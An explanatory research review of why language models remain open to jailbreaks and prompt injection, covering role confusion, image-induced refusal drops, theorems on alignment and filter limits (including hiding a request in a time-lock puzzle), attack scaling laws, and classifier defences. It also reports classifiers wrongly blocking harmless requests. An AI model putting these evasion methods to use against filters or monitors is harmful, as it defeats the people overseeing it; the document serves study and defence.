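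Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples to find out what models learn instead of roles. In each example, the system instructions set a task, and the user's text could be read either as material for that task or as a new instruction. The trained model resisted many attacks, but its answers hardly changed when the researchers swapped the system and user texts, because it had learned which kinds of task to follow rather than which role each text came from. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised its resistance to one set of attacks from 33% to 96%.

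The model then relied on another shortcut, obeying whatever came nearest the start of the text. A few harmless sentences placed before the main instruction cut its success rate in one test from 100% to below 50%. Using probes, Ye and colleagues similarly found that the later a token came, the less strongly the model represented it as system text. Inserting system tags did not change this.

Wang and colleagues suspected that ordinary tags are too weak a signal. Every token has a position number, and to strengthen the signal they left a gap of several hundred between the numbers for the system text and those for the user's text. Without the swapped examples, the gap raised resistance to attempts to extract the system instructions from 33% to 62% in Llama and from 70% to 92% in Gemma. Resistance to attempts to force a particular answer rose less, from 33% to 37% in Llama and from 37% to 50%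 in Gemma. Performance on ordinary tasks stayed about the same.

These results suggest that the architecture makes role errors easy but not inevitable. The tags do affect the activations, or a probe trained on identical passages would find nothing. But tags and style almost always agree in ordinary training data, so training rewards a model equally for using either. Swapped examples break that agreement, and they helped a great deal without any change to the architecture. More data may not be enough, though, because the model learned the second shortcut, another cue that fitted the new examples. A stronger signal for each token would make the right cue easier to learn, but training would still have to reward the model for using it.

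### Models that take or make images

Attaching an image to a request can make a multimodal model less likely to refuse. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) traces this effect by blocking later parts of the input from using information from the image. In MiMo-VL, this eliminated the drop in refusals. The model refused 96.0% of harmful requests, compared with 93.9% when it received text alone. It also refused more harmless requests, 52.7% compared with 42.6%, so the image had affected its general readiness to refuse as well as its response to harm.

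Blocking access to the image also moved refusal rates back towards the text-only level in Qwen3-VL-8B and two LLaVA models. In MiMo-VL and Qwen3-VL-8B, the image comes after the request, so it can only affect how the model processes the end of the input or the answer, where it may interfere with the refusal signal. In the LLaVA models, the image comes first, so it could instead change how the model processes the request. These results partly answer the question in *Safety at Scale* about how a weakness in one component of a multimodal model affects the other, but they don't show whether the number of image tokens matters.

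Ma and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of diffusion models to poor language understanding. One way to test this is through *concept erasure*, in which developers alter a model so that it no longer draws a particular thing. The alteration may remove the concept from the weights, or it may only break the link between the concept and the words that usually produce it. If an unusual input can bring the picture back without any change to the weights, the concept was still there. The fault would then be incomplete erasure, much as shallow safety alignment leaves a chatbot able to continue a harmful answer, and better language understanding would not remove the concept.

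Training that rewards any cue that usually works could explain both non-robust features in images and role confusion in text. In both cases, an attacker supplies the cue without the thing it normally indicates. This explanation fits the other cases less well. An attached image that lowers refusals need not imitate anything, and a concept that survives in a diffusion model would be a failure to remove knowledge. Role confusion also doesn't explain every jailbreak. Ye and colleagues apply it to attacks that impersonate a more trusted source, but a harmful request in a rare encoding can succeed even though it plainly comes from the user.

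## Whether the vulnerability can be removed

Developers could in principle correct shallow safety training and a model's reliance on misleading cues. Some researchers have tried to prove that models would still be vulnerable even then. Others reply that developers can make attacks so rare and difficult that the proofs matter little in practice.

### Behaviour that training only makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a chatbot as a mixture of two text generators:

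*P* = *αP*₋ + (1 − *α*)*P*₊,

where *P*₋ behaves badly, *P*₊ behaves well, and *α* is the weight of the bad generator before anyone has typed anything. Safety training makes *α* small, but a prompt can change the balance. If the prompt contains text that *P*₋ would be far more likely to write than *P*₊, the model continues as though *P*₋ were the source.

Suppose that each sentence from *P*₋ raises the log of the odds in its favour by *β* on average. The log odds start near −ln(1/*α*), so the two generators reach even odds after about

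ln(1/*α*)/*β* sentences.

If *α* is one in a million and *β* is 0.5, the length is about 28 sentences. Making *α* a thousand times smaller adds only about 14, because the length depends on the logarithm of *α*. The full theorem requires a few more sentences to bring the model's average behaviour close to that of *P*₋. Drawing 100 answers and showing the user only the best-behaved one adds about nine sentences.

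Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat. They fine-tuned a copy of the chatbot to be disagreeable, used it as a stand-in for *P*₋, and fed its writing to the original. For this pair *β* was about 20, far higher than in the example above. The researchers estimated from how fast the two models' predictions converged that three sentences would be enough to change the chatbot's behaviour, and it did change after about three. An instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. In the base model *β* was only a fifth as large, so Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

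Disagreeable conversation is very different from dangerous instructions, and nobody knows how to extract a real *P*₋ from a model. The theorem also assumes that *P*₋ keeps producing bad behaviour after any prompt, however long. A model that reliably broke off from harmful text, no matter how much of it came before, would contain no such *P*₋. Training on recovery examples aims to produce such a model, and the theorem doesn't show that this must fail. But the theorem and the evidence on shallow alignment both show that making bad behaviour improbable is not enough to remove the vulnerability.

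### Filters weaker than the model

Wolf and colleagues' theorem covers only the model, but companies usually add filters that screen its inputs and outputs. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that some of these filters must fail. In their proof, an attacker hides a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a long series of computing steps to solve, and puts the puzzle in a prompt that looks ordinary. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a filter that runs for much less time cannot solve it or distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

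The theorem establishes that *some* models have this weakness. To prove it, Ball and colleagues constructed a model that checks each prompt for a puzzle, solves it and obeys what it finds. They call this behaviour "stylized", but argue that an outside filter is supposed to work on any model, so one counterexample rules out a general guarantee. The result matters to a regulator who has to vouch for a model without inspecting it, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a particular chatbot can be protected.

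The theorem also applies only to filters much weaker than the model. Most real filters are, because large ones add cost and delay. Meta's Llama Guard 4, for instance, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots. But a company could pay for a filter as strong as its model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), the first version of the paper, Ball and colleagues object that someone would then have to align the filter too. This is difficult, but perhaps less so than aligning the model, because a filter only has to classify text. An attacker would also have to fool both the filter and the model with the same input.

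Another way around the theorem is to use a classifier that reads the model's activations. The model must recover a hidden request before it can obey it, and the classifier might detect the request at that point without solving the puzzle itself. OpenAI added classifiers of this kind to its safeguards against cyber misuse for GPT-5.6. The theorem doesn't establish how well they can work.

A second theorem covers filters on the model's output, including filters with more computing power than the model. It concerns outputs whose harm takes even more computing power to recognise, such as a business plan whose damage appears only when someone carries it out. Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

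### How success grows with repeated attempts

An attacker whose first attempt fails can try again. How much this helps depends on how widely requests differ in their chance of success. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, describe the share of requests that still resist after *k* attempts as roughly

*C* · *k*^(−*ν*) · e^(−*μk*),

where *C*, *ν* and *μ* depend on the model and the attack. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, *μ* is zero and the share shrinks slowly. With *ν* = 0.5, a hundred times more attempts reduce it only tenfold. If even the safest request has some fixed chance of succeeding, *μ* is positive and resistance soon collapses. With *μ* = 0.01, the exponential factor alone cuts the share to less than one in 20,000 after 1,000 attempts.

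In the experiments, repeating plain requests produced the slow pattern. Adding an optimised attack string produced the fast pattern in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, but a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to the slow pattern under attack.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both patterns with a model borrowed from the physics of particles escaping from traps. Each attempt has to cross a barrier, and succeeds with probability

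*p* = e^(−*a* − *h*/*T*),

where *a* is a fixed part of the barrier that belongs to the request, *h* is a part that varies with each random alteration of the input, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the chatbot picks its tokens. Averaged over many requests, this gives no fixed power law. The exponent keeps rising with the number of attempts, and Biroli measured an increase from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred.

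On this account, the sudden exponential collapse appears only because the datasets are small. Once only the hardest of 400 requests is left, the curve describes that single request. The trap model, fitted to data from 100 attempts, predicted the share of requests that would still be unsuccessful after up to 10,000 attempts to within a factor of about 1.2. A rival estimate from *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) was off by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. Biroli tested only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, so the exact numbers may not apply to leading systems.

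The same experiments show how unreliable counts of successful attacks can be. One automated judge flagged 4.4% of the answers as unsafe, while another flagged 0.3% of the same answers. People who checked a sample without knowing the verdicts agreed with only 14% of the first judge's flags, but 79% of the second's. Under stricter labels, up to 43 of the 400 requests never produced an unsafe answer. The claim that any request will produce one after enough attempts therefore depends heavily on who is judging.

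### Making attacks rare and expensive

In *adversarial training*, a developer searches for attacks that work and trains the model to resist them. Researchers have used this method on image models for years without making them immune to attack. OpenAI now does it at scale with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model released in September resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's attempts at prompt injection through outside material, up from 96.23%, which cut failures by a factor of 18. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

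Astra also refused fewer harmless requests than earlier models, so these gains did not come from refusing everything. Tests can overstate a model's robustness when they use the same kind of attacker as its training. OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and Astra still refused most of them.

Making models more capable may also reduce the vulnerability. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* compared more than 500 pairings of an attacking model with a target model. More capable models were better attackers, but success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. This favours defenders as long as attackers have to rely on weaker models. An expert human, or an attacker using a model as strong as the target, may not be at the same disadvantage.

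A stronger model is also more useful to anyone who does jailbreak it. Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, because the model has to process an elaborate disguise as well as answer the question. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks on science questions. Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the much stronger Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7%.

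OpenAI says that reasoning before answering helps its models apply safety policies and resist attempts to get around them, but it gives no figure for how much each additional step helps. Extra reasoning makes every answer more expensive, and Zhu and colleagues found that it also helps a jailbroken model keep its abilities.

#### Classifiers around the model

Anthropic relies heavily on *Constitutional Classifiers*, separate models that check exchanges against written rules about what to block. Access to its best models now depends on such safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone because it has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

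Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested the deployed classifiers on three earlier models with 25 harmful biology requests. Many jailbreaks almost never got past the classifiers, and some did so only by making the model's answers much worse. But one automated attack evaded the classifiers 92% to 100% of the time, with less than a 5% loss of accuracy. The researchers conclude that a company should not count on jailbreaks making its model less capable.

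Classifiers also block legitimate work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says the model's classifiers will still block some harmless requests, though fewer than those on Fable 5 did at launch. OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. Because these safeguards can also hinder harmless users, OpenAI lets people retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

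Even a small error rate matters when few requests are harmful. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and a classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest, it blocks about ten harmless requests for every harmful one it could catch. A more careful filter might make fewer mistakes, but it would need more computing power. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, notes that defences which avoid retraining the model often run it several times or call other models for a single query. This can multiply the cost of an answer and slow it down.

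### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Developers often test these defences against a fixed list of known attacks rather than attacks adapted to the defence. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a case where the two kinds of test gave very different results. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode that replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. An outside firm tested the mode against prompt injection in 72 scenarios, ten times each, and recorded no successful attacks. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for the mode, which succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

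These results are consistent because Rehberger used a different attack from those the firm tried. If the 720 trials had been independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence, but only for attacks like the firm's.

The same caution applies to Astra's results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The benchmark contains 1,810 prompt injections collected in early 2026, before Astra's release. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement against known attacks. OpenAI also tested Astra against automated attackers that adapted to its answers and had not been used to produce its training data. Astra also did better than earlier models in these tests, which is stronger evidence that the improvement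 extends to new attacks.

Human experts have kept finding ways to bypass models' safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute's testers found a single jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. In 2025 the institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which led to product fixes and further classifier training. Finding and fixing weaknesses improves a system, but it doesn't show how many remain.

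The cost of an attack can differ greatly from one company's model to another's. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Better engineering evidently provides a good deal of protection. Anthropic later said it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which is encouraging for the same reason, though a future tester could still find one.

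### Two meanings of "solved"

According to the website Superalign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that prompt injection may never be fully solved within the model because current architectures can't reliably separate data from instructions. This weakness is closely related to role confusion. The warning does not rule out a solution in a different architecture, or protection from the software around the model.

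Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises full prevention in its statements quoted here. OpenAI says its additional safeguards make jailbreaks "much more difficult", and Anthropic says it has chosen a wider safety margin while it works to make its classifiers more robust.

People who call the problem solvable are often talking about average reliability, the share of attacks that fail, while those who call it unsolvable usually mean worst-case security, which requires every feasible attack to fail. Astra's 99.79% is an average over individual queries. OpenAI uses a stricter measure in its tests with adaptive attackers, where the model passes only if it withstands every attempt within a given budget.

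How much the average failure rate matters depends on how many chances an attacker gets. In the scaling models above, an attacker can keep trying without consequence, but a company can watch for repeated attempts. OpenAI makes Astra more cautious with accounts it considers risky. This helps less against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need an account and one web page can reach many people's assistants. Astra's average failure rate in OpenAI's test was 0.21%. If an attack worked at that rate and 10,000 assistants read the page, it would succeed against about 21 of them.

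The damage also depends on what an assistant can do without its user's approval. If it must ask before it sends money or deletes files, those 21 failures may do little harm. A jailbreak that extracts instructions for a weapon is different, because the attacker needs only one good answer and can share it with anyone.
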